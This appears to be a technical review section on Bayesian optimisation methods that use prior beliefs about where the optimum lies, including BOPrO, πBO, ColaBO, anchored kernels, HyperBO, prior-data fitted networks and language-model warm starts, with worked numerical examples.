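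A prior over functions implies a belief about where the maximum is, though few users work it out. Under a constant mean and a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1, the score has an average of 0.28 peaks inside the unit interval, so the best thickness is at one end of the range, 0 or 1, with probability at least 72 per cent. A constant mean and a stationary kernel also make the prior symmetric about the midpoint of the range. Thicknesses of 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore equally likely to be the best at any length-scale, and the engineer needs another way to express her belief about where the optimum is.

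Souza, Nardi and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum*, give the example of Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. Many of its users know that the best learning rate is usually within a factor of ten of 0.001, but cannot predict a new network's accuracy. They can sketch a probability distribution over learning rates, but to specify a kernel they would have to say how two scores are correlated, which nobody observes directly.

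Experts tend to tune by hand when their software cannot use what they know about good designs. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of papers from two machine-learning conferences, which found that Bayesian optimisation accounted for less than 7 per cent of tuning. Experts can instead narrow the search range, but the optimiser then cannot find a design outside it.

### BOPrO

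BOPrO (Souza et al.) combines the user's belief with an ordinary GP. For maximisation, each iteration has four steps.

1. For each design, the GP posterior gives the probability M(x) that the score would be in the top 5 per cent of those seen so far.
2. BOPrO computes a "good" score, P(x) × M(x)^(t/β). Here P(x) is the user's belief, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, t is the number of iterations so far, and β sets how long the belief lasts.
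3. It computes a "bad" score in the same way from 1 − P(x) and 1 − M(x).
4. It evaluates the design with the highest ratio of good to bad.

The ratio is the odds from the belief multiplied by the model's odds raised to the power t/β. Suppose β is 10, as in the experiments, and the engineer is choosing between two rails. The belief is 0.9 for rail A and 0.1 for rail B, and the model's probabilities are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. If these numbers stay fixed, BOPrO ranks A higher up to iteration 24 and B higher from iteration 25.

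In tests on four functions with two to eight variables, BOPrO with a strong belief about the optimum needed on average 15 iterations to match what a standard GP search reached in 100. Souza and his co-authors created the belief artificially by centring a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a random point about 0.01 from the true optimum. Few experts know the optimum so precisely, and a belief ten times as wide gave worse results on every function.

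A test on chip design is closer to real use. A developer who was not involved in the research wrote down his beliefs about three designs, and nobody changed them afterwards. BOPrO found designs that ran 2.68, 1.06 and 10.4 times as fast as the developer's own best attempts. A search without the beliefs also did well, but BOPrO reached good designs 1.4 to 1.6 times sooner than it did on two of the problems and ended with a design 1.28 times as fast on the third. The study repeated each search only five times.

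Souza and his co-authors tested BOPrO on a function of one variable, with a misleading belief that favoured a local optimum. BOPrO searched there first, but moved to the global optimum within 20 iterations. They also prove that, as the iterations continue, BOPrO's choice approaches the design with the highest probability of improvement under the model alone. The belief therefore eventually stops mattering, but the proof does not show how quickly this happens or guarantee that the search finds the optimum.

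### πBO

πBO is simpler, and it works with EI, the upper confidence bound and other rules that look one step ahead. It multiplies the acquisition function by the belief and lets the belief fade:

αₙ(x) × π(x)^(β/n),

where αₙ(x) is the acquisition function at iteration n, π(x) is the user's probability density for the location of the optimum, and β sets her confidence in it. Hvarfner and his co-authors set β to a tenth of the budget, which for 65 runs is 6.5.

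Suppose the engineer's belief is a normal distribution centred at 0.2, but the best rail is at 0.8. The table shows how many times larger EI must be at 0.8 than at 0.2 for πBO to rank 0.8 above 0.2.

| Run | Belief with standard deviation 0.25 | Belief with standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 15 billion |
| 13 | 4.2 | 8,100 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 49 |
| 65 | 1.3 | 6.0 |

Before run 7 the exponent β/n is above 1, so πBO uses a sharper belief than the engineer stated. A wide belief does little harm even when it is wrong, but a narrow one keeps the search near 0.2 for much of the budget, unless the results there reduce EI almost to zero.

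Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of πBO with EI, over objectives with bounded RKHS norm, is at most

(max π / min π)^(β/n)

times that of ordinary EI. The factor tends to 1 as n grows, so πBO keeps the convergence rate that Bull proved for EI, whatever the belief. The proof uses Bull's assumptions, with the length-scales and signal variance fixed, and it requires a belief that is positive everywhere.

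The factor can still be large at the last of the engineer's 65 runs, where it is 1.7 for the wide belief in the table and 25 for the narrow one. With six variables and the same belief about each, it is 22 for the wide belief and about 200 million for the narrow one. The theorem therefore rules out permanent damage, but its guarantee is weak for a search of ordinary length.

The experiments compared πBO with a standard search. Both started at the point most likely to be optimal under the prior belief, so any gain came from using the belief afterwards. On three problems with two to eight variables and 100 iterations, πBO's regret was up to ten times smaller than the standard search's for both strong and weak beliefs. With a narrow belief placed in the worst region, πBO recovered to about the same regret as the standard search.

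Hvarfner and his co-authors also report a 12.5-fold speedup on ImageNette, a small image-classification task, where πBO did better after 4 iterations than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50. On a medical imaging task the speedup was 2.5-fold. They centred the beliefs on the published default settings, which the original developers had found by tuning, and the comparison leaves out those earlier evaluations. This reflects practice fairly, since users have access to the defaults, but the speedup depends on somebody having already tuned a similar system.

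### ColaBO

πBO uses the user's belief only to reweight the acquisition function and leaves the model unchanged. *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Hutter and Nardi, 2024) puts the belief into the prior over functions instead. Its method, ColaBO, draws many functions from the GP prior and finds where each one peaks. It weights each function by the user's belief at that location, then adjusts the function to pass through the data. The acquisition function is a weighted average over the adjusted functions.

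Suppose there are only two sampled functions. One peaks at 0.4, with a score of 1.5 there and 0.2 at 0.9. The other peaks at 0.9, with a score of 1.5 there and 0.3 at 0.4. With equal weights, the forecasts are 0.90 at 0.4 and 0.85 at 0.9. If the engineer thinks an optimum at 0.4 is four times as likely as one at 0.9, the forecast rises to 1.26 at 0.4 and falls to 0.46 at 0.9.

The same method works with other kinds of belief. An engineer who is sure that no rail can score above 2 can discard every sampled function that exceeds 2, and one who thinks rail A scores higher than rail B can favour the functions in which it does.

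ColaBO weights each sampled function by the position of its peak before the function is adjusted to the data, although the adjustment can move the peak. Exact Bayesian updating would use the final position. The shortcut probably helps when the belief is wrong, because a sampled function with a high peak in the wrong place keeps its weight but loses its peak once the engineer has tested a rail there.

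Hvarfner, Hutter and Nardi compared ColaBO with πBO on five test functions with four to seven variables. When the belief was about 10 per cent away from the optimum, the two did about equally well and were much faster than ordinary search. When the belief was as far from the optimum as possible, ColaBO usually caught up with ordinary search within 20 evaluations per variable, while πBO was misled more often. These results are less favourable to πBO than those in its own paper. On three neural-network tuning tasks, with 40 evaluations each, ColaBO finished best on two and tied on the third.

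ColaBO takes tens of seconds to choose each new point, which hardly matters beside a twenty-hour simulation. A more serious limit is that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables in the belief. The approximation it uses to draw functions is also less accurate for the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 than for the squared exponential. The evidence for its robustness is experimental, and it has no convergence theorem like the one for πBO.

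### Kernels with a preferred region

A kernel can also favour a region directly. Eduardo and Gutmann, in *Bayesian Optimization with Informative Covariance*, choose an anchor x₀, a design that they expect to be good, and raise the prior variance around it:

variance at x = σ_p² × (1 + (1/r − 1) b(x)),

where b(x) is a bump that equals 1 at the anchor and falls to 0 far away, σ_p² is the variance far from the anchor, and r is between 0 and 1. They also shorten the length-scale near the anchor, to r times its usual value. If r is 0.25 and σ_p is 1, the prior standard deviation is 2 at the anchor and 1 far from it. With a prior mean of 0 and a multiplier of 2, the upper confidence bound before any runs is 4 at the anchor and 2 elsewhere.

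This prior makes very bad scores near the anchor as likely as very good ones. It draws the search there only because acquisition functions favour uncertain points. A quadratic mean instead predicts high scores near its peak.

Eduardo and Gutmann tested both on a 100-variable function. They had moved its optimum away from the centre of the space, where the fixed anchor was and where the quadratic mean predicts the best values. The table gives the share of the possible improvement each method achieved, averaged over 200 evaluations. A perfect search would score 1.

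| Model | Smaller shift | Larger shift |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary kernel | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Stationary kernel, quadratic mean | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Cylindrical kernel | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Anchor fixed at the centre | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Anchor at the best design so far | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The anchored kernel tolerated an optimum away from the centre, while the quadratic mean did much worse than using no location information. On the 20-variable Styblinski–Tang function, however, the centre is a bad design and the optimum is far away, and the fixed anchor did worse than the stationary kernel. Moving the anchor to the best design found so far solved this problem, but that version no longer uses outside knowledge.

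Outside knowledge still helped where it was good. In a search over 100 neural network weights, the best method was anchored at a solution from an earlier search.

The theoretical argument for these kernels is that each evaluation's regret is at most proportional to the posterior standard deviation, so a smaller variance far from the anchor lowers the bound on regret. The argument holds only if the narrower error bars still contain the objective, which they may not if the anchor is badly placed.

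### Gaussian processes fitted to earlier tasks

The engineer may have records instead of opinions. If her company has crash-tested five earlier cars at the same thicknesses, she can estimate the mean and covariance of the scores directly. Suppose these are the results.

| Thickness | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
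| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The variances are 0.060 at thickness 0.2 and 0.104 at 0.7, and the covariance is 0.072, so the correlation is 0.91. If a sixth car scores 0.5 at thickness 0.2, the forecast at 0.7 is 1.1 + (0.072/0.060) × 0.4 = 1.58, with a standard deviation of 0.13. One run gives her a precise forecast half the range away, without her having to choose a length-scale.

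*Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a method called HyperBO. It fits a mean function, a kernel and a noise variance to records from many earlier tasks. The mean function is a small neural network, and the kernel is a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 applied to the network's last hidden layer, so the fitted prior can be non-stationary. When all tasks share the same inputs, HyperBO fits the model to the estimated means and covariances, as in the example. When the inputs differ, it maximises the average marginal likelihood over tasks.

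HyperBO then keeps this prior fixed throughout the new search. This avoids estimating the length-scale from points selected using an earlier estimate, but it also prevents the new task's results from correcting the prior.

The main assumption is that the earlier objectives and the new one are independent draws from the same Gaussian process. If the sixth car is electric, with a heavy battery under the floor, the company's records may not apply. A score of 0.5 at thickness 0.7 would be eight standard deviations below the forecast, yet the model's error bars would stay narrow. Past tasks help only under an assumption that links them to the next one, as Wolpert argued about the professors' record.

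Even when the assumption holds, error bars estimated from a few earlier tasks are too narrow. Wang and colleagues prove that, when all N earlier tasks cover the same finite set of inputs, the posterior variance estimated before evaluation t averages (N − t)/N of the correct variance. In the example, N is 5 and t is 2, so the correction raises the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.17. With 23 earlier tasks, the estimated standard deviation is about 72 per cent of the correct value after ten evaluations and 36 per cent after nineteen.

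They also prove that the simple regret of HyperBO approaches a limit set by the noise if N exceeds T + 4 log(12/δ), where N is the number of earlier tasks, T is the number of evaluations and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For 65 runs at 95 per cent confidence, the engineer would need 87 earlier cars. With 23 earlier tasks, the theorem covers only one evaluation at that confidence level.

In practice the method needs much less, because a kernel with few parameters can learn from many points on each task. In one demonstration, Wang and her co-authors fitted a GP to three earlier functions with 200 points each and used it to predict a fourth from three observations. An ordinary GP fitted only to those three observations matched them more closely, but its negative log-likelihood over the whole function (lower is better) was 1,133. The pre-trained model scored −245 despite having the wrong type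 of kernel, and the true prior scored −285.

For a realistic test, the team spent about 12,000 machine-days training neural networks with roughly 50,000 combinations of settings. The resulting dataset, PD1, has 24 tasks, each defined by a model, a dataset and a batch size, and four settings to tune, including the learning rate and momentum. HyperBO reached the best accuracy at least 3 times as fast as the best alternative on PD1, and at least 10 times as fast as its competitors on HPO-B, a collection of tuning problems for older kinds of model. *Pre-training helps Bayesian optimization too*, a short companion paper (2022), adds that the earlier data can be a large archive or just a few related searches.

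Of the 24 tasks in PD1, 21 have the same model and dataset as another task and differ from it only in batch size. A user whose past tasks are less similar should expect a smaller gain.

### Networks trained on sampled functions

A GP requires a kernel, and its posterior can be computed exactly only because all the distributions involved are normal. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) needs only a program that can draw functions from the prior. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, trained on a very large number of small artificial datasets.

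1. The program draws a function from the prior and evaluates it at random inputs.
2. The network receives all but some of the points and predicts a probability distribution for the hidden ones.
3. Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the hidden values.

The example with three thicknesses shows why this produces Bayesian forecasts. Suppose the program draws with equal probability from the six objectives that change value at most once along the range. Among the draws where a fails, c passes two times in three, so the network does best in training if it gives a pass at c a probability of 2/3, which is the posterior probability. If the program drew from all eight objectives equally, the best forecast would always be 1/2, and the network would learn to ignore the result at a when forecasting c.

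After training, the network makes predictions from the user's real data in a single pass, without fitting any hyperparameters. In *PFNs4BO*, Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023) used such networks in place of a GP. To test the approximation, they compared the network with a GP with hyperparameters fitted in the usual way. They drew 1,000 problems from the prior for each of three sizes and gave each method 50 evaluations.

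| Variables | Network better | GP better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 206 | 555 |
| 2 | 154 | 144 | 702 |
| 10 | 171 | 169 | 660 |

The network adds almost nothing to the search on problems drawn from the prior. Its advantage is that it can use priors that are hard to write as a kernel. Müller and his colleagues trained one version on functions in which 30 per cent of the variables had no effect, and this improved results on the largest tuning problems.

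They then tested the networks on 105 tuning tasks. The best network beat all five rivals on HPO-B. On Bayesmark, when both started from a standard spread of points, it did as well as or slightly worse than HEBO, a strong GP-based optimiser whose prior it imitated. A network trained with random neural networks as its prior did about as well as the best rival on HPO-B but lost to HEBO on the other two benchmarks. The choice of prior therefore mattered more than the use of a network.

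A PFN can also take a belief about the optimum as an extra input. The user gives an interval and a confidence ρ. With probability ρ, the function is drawn from those whose maximum lies in the interval, and otherwise it is drawn from the ordinary prior. If the interval covers a quarter of the range and the ordinary prior spreads the optimum evenly, a ρ of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 that the interval contains the optimum. The belief does not have to be faded out on a schedule, because it is part of the prior and the data can outweigh it.

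This belief brought a large improvement on PD1, but Müller and colleagues had derived it from the locations of the optima in all 18 test tasks. They deliberately kept it vague, and random sampling from it did worse than every Bayesian optimiser. Still, the result shows how much a belief helps when it is known to be right, and an engineer with a new problem cannot obtain one that way.

Using a PFN means assuming that the real objective resembles the functions it was trained on. Müller and his co-authors found that their networks do worse than GPs on data that are very unlikely under the prior. A GP still has a formula that fits any data, while a network has not been trained on such cases. The released network also accepts at most 18 variables, as *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024) notes.

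TabPFN and TabICL are newer networks with much broader training. They are tabular foundation models, trained on a wide range of artificial tables to make predictions for any table of data. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026) tested both without tuning on two standard materials benchmarks and found them "highly competitive" with GPs and tree-based models. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN. *α-PFN* (2026) uses the TabPFN architecture to speed up entropy search, a family of acquisition functions that choose the evaluation expected to reveal most about the optimum.

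*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) gives a less favourable comparison, based on predictions for 29 test functions. A GP had smaller errors than TabPFN on 14 functions and larger errors on 14, with one tie. The GP's forecasts ranked the designs better than TabPFN's on 12 functions and worse on 17. On one function a radial basis function network, a much older and simpler method, had an error of 73, against 388 for TabPFN and 573 for the GP. Prediction errors do not always determine how well a search goes, as the linear models in high dimensions showed.

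### Language models as a source of beliefs

A language model trained on text about many tuning problems can propose designs from a written description of a problem. Its proposals act as samples from a prior over the optimum's location, and the simplest way to use them is as starting points.

*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. Searches that started from the model's proposals had lower regret throughout than those that started from random or evenly spread points, and the fullest problem description gave the best results. The proposed settings were also correlated with each other, unlike independent random samples. Beliefs about such correlations are hard to get from people, who usually describe one variable at a time.

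In software engineering, *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) tested searches that began with only four examples. On problems with few variables, starts from a language model ranked in the top group every time, while random starts did so 27 per cent of the time. On problems with many variables, this advantage disappeared and GP methods did best, perhaps because written advice covers the few settings that people discuss and seldom explains how a hundred of them interact.

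Some methods keep asking the language model for proposals during the search. In *LLINBO* (2025), a GP checks each proposal before it is evaluated. To test whether the benefit came only from good starting points, the study gave an ordinary GP search the same starting points from GPT-5 mini and ran both methods 50 times on each of three functions with six or eight variables. Two versions of LLINBO had lower regret than the GP search on all three functions, and a third did at least as well.

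Ackley, Hartmann and Levy are standard test functions whose formulas appear in many textbooks and software packages. Ackley's minimum is at zero on every variable and Levy's is at one, so a language model that recognises the function can propose the answer without searching. A model could also recall answers to tuning problems on popular datasets, for which many people have published good settings. To rule this out, researchers can hide the function's name and move its optimum to an unpublished place. A model that recalls a published optimum would lose its advantage on the shifted function, while one that reasons from the description of a real problem should keep it.
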